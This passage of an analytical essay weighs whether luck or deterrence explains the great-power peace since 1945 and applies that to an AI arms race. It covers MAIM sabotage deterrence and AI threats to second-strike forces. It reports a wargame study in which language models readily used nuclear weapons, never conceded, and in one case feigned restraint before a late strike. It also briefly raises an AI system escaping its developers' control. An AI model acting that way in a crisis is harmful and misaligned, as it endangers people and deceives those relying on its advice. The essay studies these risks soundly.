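| Major powers on both sides since 1816 (Siverson and Ward) | one in about 20 years | 73 years since Korea | about 3% |
| Between great powers, modern average (Rendall) | one in about 50 years | 81 years since 1945 | about 20% |
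| As deadly as the Second World War (Clauset) | one in about 161 years | 81 years since 1945 | about 60% |

The last three probabilities are based on the assumption that the risk of war is constant. The 3 per cent figure is probably too low, because wars come in clusters. Three of the ten wars on Siverson and Ward's list, for example, began in 1938 and 1939. Even so, luck does not easily explain why wars of any size between great powers have become so rare, though the absence of a third world war is quite compatible with luck.

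The peace since 1945 is compatible with luck, but that does not show that luck caused it. Suppose that great-power wars used to come twice a century on average and became impossible in 1945. A statistician who knew only the dates of wars could not yet detect the change, because the chance of such a long gap under the old rate would not fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold until the 2090s, about 150 years after 1945.

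Clauset accepts that his test has little power with so few large wars and cannot rule out a change, though he thinks it rules out a dramatic one. It may do so for large wars in general, but not for wars between great powers, because his count gives a war between any two states the same weight. As he says, Europe may have become peaceful while wars elsewhere grew more common and kept the total steady. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect a change sooner.

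### One per cent a year

The nuclear age has left a record of incidents that could have led to nuclear war, whereas most wars leave no record of how often they nearly happened. In 1995, for example, Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile, and the warning reached Boris Yeltsin.

In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2024) considers someone who, in October 1962, put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at 25 per cent and expected an equally severe crisis in 4 per cent of years. Those estimates imply a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year (0.25 × 0.04). Even at that alarming rate, getting through the next 62 years without nuclear war was slightly more likely than not, with a probability of about 54 per cent (0.99⁶²).

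The quiet years should still change the estimate somewhat, by an amount that depends on how sure the person was to begin with. With a broad prior, which allows a yearly risk of anything from almost nothing to several per cent and averages 1 per cent, they lower the estimate to 0.637 per cent. With a narrow prior, already concentrated near 1 per cent, they lower it only to 0.986 per cent. The 62 quiet years matter more in the first case because the broad prior has roughly the weight of a century of observation with one war in it, while the narrow prior has the weight of more than four thousand years.

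Dynomight compares this to a dinner at which each guest has to pull the trigger of a revolver. A guest who survives learns that her revolver is empty if some are full and the rest empty, but learns nothing about it if every revolver has bullets in half its chambers. Dynomight prefers the broad prior for nuclear war, because nobody understands the politics well enough to be sure of a figure near 1 per cent. That is surely right, so the absence of a nuclear war is modest evidence of safety.

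The near misses are evidence both for and against luck. If there had been ten independent crises, each with a 25 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been under 6 per cent. Either the world was very lucky or most of those crises carried a lower risk, and the second is easier to believe. But even at 5 per cent each, ten crises would have meant a 40 per cent chance of war.

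Rendall worries about what happens if the risk of nuclear war never goes away. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 63 per cent over a century and 99 per cent over about 460 years. At Dynomight's lower figure of 0.637 per cent, the chance reaches 99 per cent after about 720 years. Rendall thinks the real risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. He compares deterrence to flying, where skilled pilots and good design account for most safe landings but no airline can expect never to have a crash.

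The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the risk staying constant or at least not falling towards zero. If the risk began at 1 per cent a year and halved every fifty years, the chance that a nuclear war would ever happen would be only about half. Rendall allows for this, since he says that war is on the way "barring major change" and wants governments to make such a change. His argument is compatible with deterrence having worked very well so far, because a policy that prevents war in 99 years out of 100 can account for most of an eighty-year peace and still fail within a few centuries.

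### Histories without observers

Some writers object to treating survival as ordinary evidence, as the reasoning above does, because nobody would be here to record the opposite result. They are describing an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave observers. In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them.

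Their model, as Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs it, concerns giant volcanic eruptions. In each period an eruption happens with probability P, and life survives it with probability Q. A period can therefore go in three ways:

- no eruption, with probability 1 − P
- an eruption that life survives, with probability PQ
- an eruption that ends life, with probability P(1 − Q)

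Only the first two leave anyone to study the record, and together they have probability 1 − P + PQ. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in a share PQ/(1 − P + PQ) of periods. The true probability P is larger than this share by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which is how much the record seems to understate the danger. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. Eruptions then happen in half of all periods, but survivors expect to find them in one period out of eleven. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and for events certain to kill everyone the 2010 paper concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

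Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the formula but not the conclusion. The formula describes what survivors will see when P is already known. Real survivors have to work out P from what they have seen and from the fact that they survived, which would have been unlikely if P were high.

A small example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and P is either 1/2 or 1/11. Life is about 280 times more likely to last eleven periods if P is 1/11. Given that life lasted, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if P is 1/2. Overall, the evidence favours 1/11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1. The same reasoning applies to other records, because the probability of a record with k survived eruptions in n periods contains Q only as the factor Q^k, which is the same for every value of P and so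 does not affect the comparison between them.

Thomas argues that the survivors' own peril is irrelevant by imagining a Martian who studies the same record. She would have been alive even if everyone on Earth had died, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can infer P from the frequency. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to infer anything different. *Anthropics made easy?* applies Bayes' theorem directly to the Cold War. Survival is more probable if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so learning that humanity survived raises the probability that it was safe.

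### The best case for the shadow

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can dispute a step that Thomas admits is controversial. He holds that people should match their expectations to the ordinary chances once they know who they are. If they should instead do so before they know, then learning that they are a particular person is evidence that the world will end early, because that discovery is more likely in a world with few people than in one with many. This is a version of the doomsday argument, and it would raise estimates of extinction risk even for people with a clean record.

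Survival is still evidence about how dangerous the Cold War was. Suppose it carried either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of survival was then 1 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so survival favours the second by 90 to 1. The two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers treat a person as a random choice from different groups. One uses the observers in the world that exists, and the other uses all those who might have existed. Both rules give the same 90 to 1 ratio if there is only one inhabited world and its population after survival is the same in both cases.

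The many-worlds version is stronger. Suppose there are vast numbers of worlds with a history like ours. Humanity will survive in some of them even if the risk of extinction is 99 per cent, and everyone living after the danger will look back on a history without extinction. If one reasons as a random member of that group, survival was certain whether the risk was high or low, so it is no evidence of how large the risk was. The argument resembles a well-known reply to the claim that the laws of physics are too well suited to life to be an accident. If there are enough universes, some will suit life, and only those will contain anyone to observe them.

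The argument works only if it leaves out everyone who lived before the danger. Suppose that, in worlds that survive, as many people live after the danger as before it. About 1 per cent of all people then live afterwards if the risk is 99 per cent, and about 47 per cent do if the risk is 10 per cent. Living afterwards therefore favours the lower risk by about 48 to 1, even if there are many worlds. Leaving out the earlier people also has the odd consequence that someone who had survived a hundred pulls of a trigger could never conclude that the gun was probably empty.

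### Wars that leave witnesses

A simpler limit on the shadow applies to the long peace even if Thomas is wrong. The Second World War killed about 2 per cent of the world's population and left over two billion people who knew about it. If Q is the share of people who survive, it is about 0.98 for such a war, and the factor for a P of 0.5 is only 1.01. A third world war fought with conventional weapons would also leave most people alive to know about it.

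Most nuclear wars would probably leave many observers too. jefftk (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, argues that a failure of deterrence in the Cold War would have killed billions but not everyone, so the bias is only as large as the ratio of today's population to what it would have been after such a war. If half of all possible histories included a nuclear war that halved the population, a third of the people alive today across those histories would live in one where the war had happened. If the war killed 95 per cent, the share would be one in twenty-one.

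The evidence is the absence of a nuclear war, and even a farmer in a ruined country would know if there had been one. A defender can reply that survivors would have few universities and little time for probability theory, so almost everyone who discusses the question would live in a peaceful history. But survivors would have the evidence whether or not they discussed it. The shadow could hide much of the risk only if nuclear war left almost nobody alive, and for wars of that kind the case for counting the quiet years as evidence depends on Thomas's argument.

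## What the long peace is taken to show about an AI arms race

The United States and China are competing to build more capable AI, and people who worry about that competition often look to the long peace for guidance. Some want to copy the deterrence that they think kept the peace. Others fear that AI will weaken that deterrence. Still others treat survival since 1945 as evidence of how well people handle dangerous technology in general.

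### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known attempt to copy nuclear deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, and that a government that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

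The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this to happen by default, but they want governments to make it safer, for instance by discussing red lines, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, checked the idea against seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence reliable. They judged four of them missing and three doubtful. The main differences are:

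| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Devastation of the attacker's country after it attacks | Sabotage of a rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| Visibility | Sensors detect missile launches | Data centres are visible, but new algorithms are not |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully autonomous AI research, or some earlier point |
| Survival of the threat | Hidden weapons survive a first strike | The rival may protect its project or finish it first |

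In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, which was stable because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, but reply that it therefore needs neither a surviving retaliatory force nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

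This answers some objections, but it also removes most of the support that the long peace could give MAIM. MAIM's real precedents are sabotage campaigns, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists those against Nazi Germany's bomb project and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. All three targets were much weaker than the United States. North Korea built its bomb anyway, and the United States and Iran went to war in 2026.

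The threatened loss is also smaller. Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. David Abecassis adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

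A one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation would deter almost any attack, but a government with a one-in-ten chance of evading sabotage might still race if success would bring lasting dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it would steer the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. That is a fair case for MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but it is a much weaker claim than the one usually made for nuclear deterrence.

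### Seeing the rival's progress

The satellites that Gaddis credited with helping to keep the peace can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what is running inside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it owed so much to better algorithms. He writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and needlessly sabotage it, or might miss a real breakthrough. If each side is more afraid of missing a breakthrough than of sabotaging a harmless project, both will be tempted to act early.

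Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and checks on where chips are located would help. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept these measures. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections that a state already needs in order to know when to carry it out. His objection seems right for the early stages, when neither side has inspectors in place, though cruder intelligence might be enough to start the bargaining.

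The red line has a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They think rivals would have months or years to respond under most forecasts. Abecassis thinks the process could be too fast for that, and that capabilities will approach the line so smoothly that no single step justifies an attack. The second point is stronger now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

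Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But an attacker knows when it is trying to black out a country, while a laboratory that makes its research slightly more automated each month may not know that it has done anything provocative. As Gaddis described, the superpowers learned to live with unwritten rules, but they learned some of them through crises over Berlin and Cuba.

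### Whether the threat would last

MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to block the attack.

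Governments would therefore have to leave their most valuable projects exposed on purpose. Mutual assured destruction also depended on vulnerability, and governments never liked it, as Nina Tannenwald, a scholar of nuclear restraint, points out in a *Book Review Roundtable* on a 1989 book by Jervis. American presidents kept trying to escape it through missile defence and nuclear superiority, and in 2002 George W. Bush abandoned the treaty that limited missile defences. Countries stayed vulnerable to nuclear attack because nobody found a reliable defence. Data centres are easier to protect than cities, if only because developers can bury them or spread the work among many sites.

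Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. The figures are guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not. They also don't cover whether the standoff would last for years.

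### Finding the missiles

AI could also weaken existing nuclear deterrence. Software that searches satellite images, sonar recordings and other data for faint patterns might find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that second-strike capability depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this could happen well before superintelligence.

The more targets an attacker has to destroy, the better its detection would have to become. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is only about 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 37 per cent. But if the country relies on four submarines at sea, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one gives the attacker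 an 81 per cent chance of destroying all four. Small arsenals that depend on one kind of weapon are therefore the most vulnerable. Better missile defence would add to the danger, because it could stop the few missiles that survived.

The calculation also assumes the weapons fail independently. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many at once, so it might be a greater danger than better detection. Delaney answers that states can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks. He thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Mazarr also doubts that AI will produce a disarming weapon, because he expects progress to come in many uneven steps that give rivals time to adapt.

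They are probably right about large arsenals in the near future. However, a government may lose confidence in its second-strike capability while that capability is still intact. If it suspects that an enemy can find its submarines, it may plan to launch its missiles on warning, before an attack lands. That would make a false alarm like the Norwegian rocket of 1995 more dangerous, and so reduce crisis stability even if no submarine had been found.

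Faster decisions could have the same effect. Software that processes warning data in seconds might give a leader more time to think, but that extra time is lost if the other side's forces also move faster. Automating retaliation is attractive because an attacker cannot frighten a machine out of responding. Recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, but it does so by removing the person who might recognise a false alarm.

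### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Defence ministries are already exploring AI as an adviser in crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

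On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

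Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents worsened its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won six out of eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the end, which an accident turned into all-out war.

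Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may have caused part of the change. The sample is small, and AI companies have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. No people played the same games, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Researchers have since tested newer systems, for example in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

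A more serious limitation is that a player could win by nuclear attack. Two games ended at the deadline with a nuclear strike that counted as a knockout. Jervis expected even the side that came out better in a nuclear war to regret it, and a game that can be won this way removes much of that regret. The results are therefore weak evidence that real AI advisers would ignore nuclear deterrence, but better evidence that a model can look cautious until it faces final defeat. A government that thought it was about to lose an AI race might put its advisers in that position.

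### A bet made in 1945

People also cite the long peace in arguments about whether humanity can manage AI at all. In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described two camps among people who work on existential risk. One sees a record of near misses and reckless decisions, while the other sees that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Shlegeris said that the first camp, which included him, tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent, while the second tended to put it at 1 to 10 per cent.

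Shlegeris imagined the two camps betting in 1945. He conceded that the optimists would have won the bet on how many nuclear weapons countries would fire in the next fifty years. But he might have given the peaceful result a 30 per cent chance, so losing would not have embarrassed him much. He thought he would have won most bets on conduct, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. He would have given about a 30 per cent chance to reckless acts that he thought the optimists would have given 5 per cent.

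On those figures, each reckless act favours his view by six to one. If the optimists had given the peaceful result a 90 per cent chance, that result would favour their view by three to one, so a single reckless act would outweigh it. But the bets on conduct show how carelessly governments behave, while the bets on the outcome show how often carelessness ends in disaster, so someone can lose the bets on conduct and still be right that disaster is unlikely.

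Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took roughly this position in the replies, arguing that the lack of really bad failures suggests some "filter" prevents them, even if nobody knows what it is. Another commenter suggested that the filter might be an observer selection effect. Shah answered that no man-made disaster has killed even 10 per cent of humanity, and that the selection effect is small for disasters of that size.

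Shah's inference is reasonable for nuclear war, but it is unclear what prevented one, so the same restraint is hard to rely on elsewhere. If it was the fear of retaliation, it may not restrain a company that expects its new system to be safe. An AI system that escapes its developers' control could also do harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, whereas the world could tolerate nine nuclear-armed states as long as none of them launched a nuclear attack. For the danger of losing control of AI, efforts to stop countries building the bomb are a better comparison, and they slowed its spread without ending it.

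### What each explanation implies for AI

If nuclear deterrence kept the peace, a secure ability to retaliate matters most. Governments should then protect submarines and command systems from AI-assisted attack, keep people in charge of launch decisions, and be wary of any plan that involves missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres. Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilised the Cold War and favours resilience, which is closer to second-strike capability than MAIM is. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that superintelligence might defeat nuclear retaliation, in which case protecting deterrence means stopping the project. The disagreement depends largely on whether hidden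 weapons could survive a much more capable opponent.

If the great powers stayed at peace because they were satisfied and had no reason to fight, as John Mueller argues, the main danger is a state afraid that losing the AI race would be catastrophic. A government that expects permanent subjugation might, as Jervis argued, prefer even a losing war. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Reassuring rivals would then matter more than the balance of forces, but it would be hard because a state that gained overwhelming power could break its earlier promises. Mazarr reports that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. Leaders who talk about AI as a race for permanent dominance make that expectation more likely.

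If luck kept the peace, the precedent would not show that deterrence can contain the dangers of a new technology, or that governments can safely get through repeated crises. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and an AI race adds another percentage point. Over ten years the total risk rises from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, and having survived the Cold War does nothing to reduce it. It would be sensible to have fewer crises, since nobody could count on getting through them.
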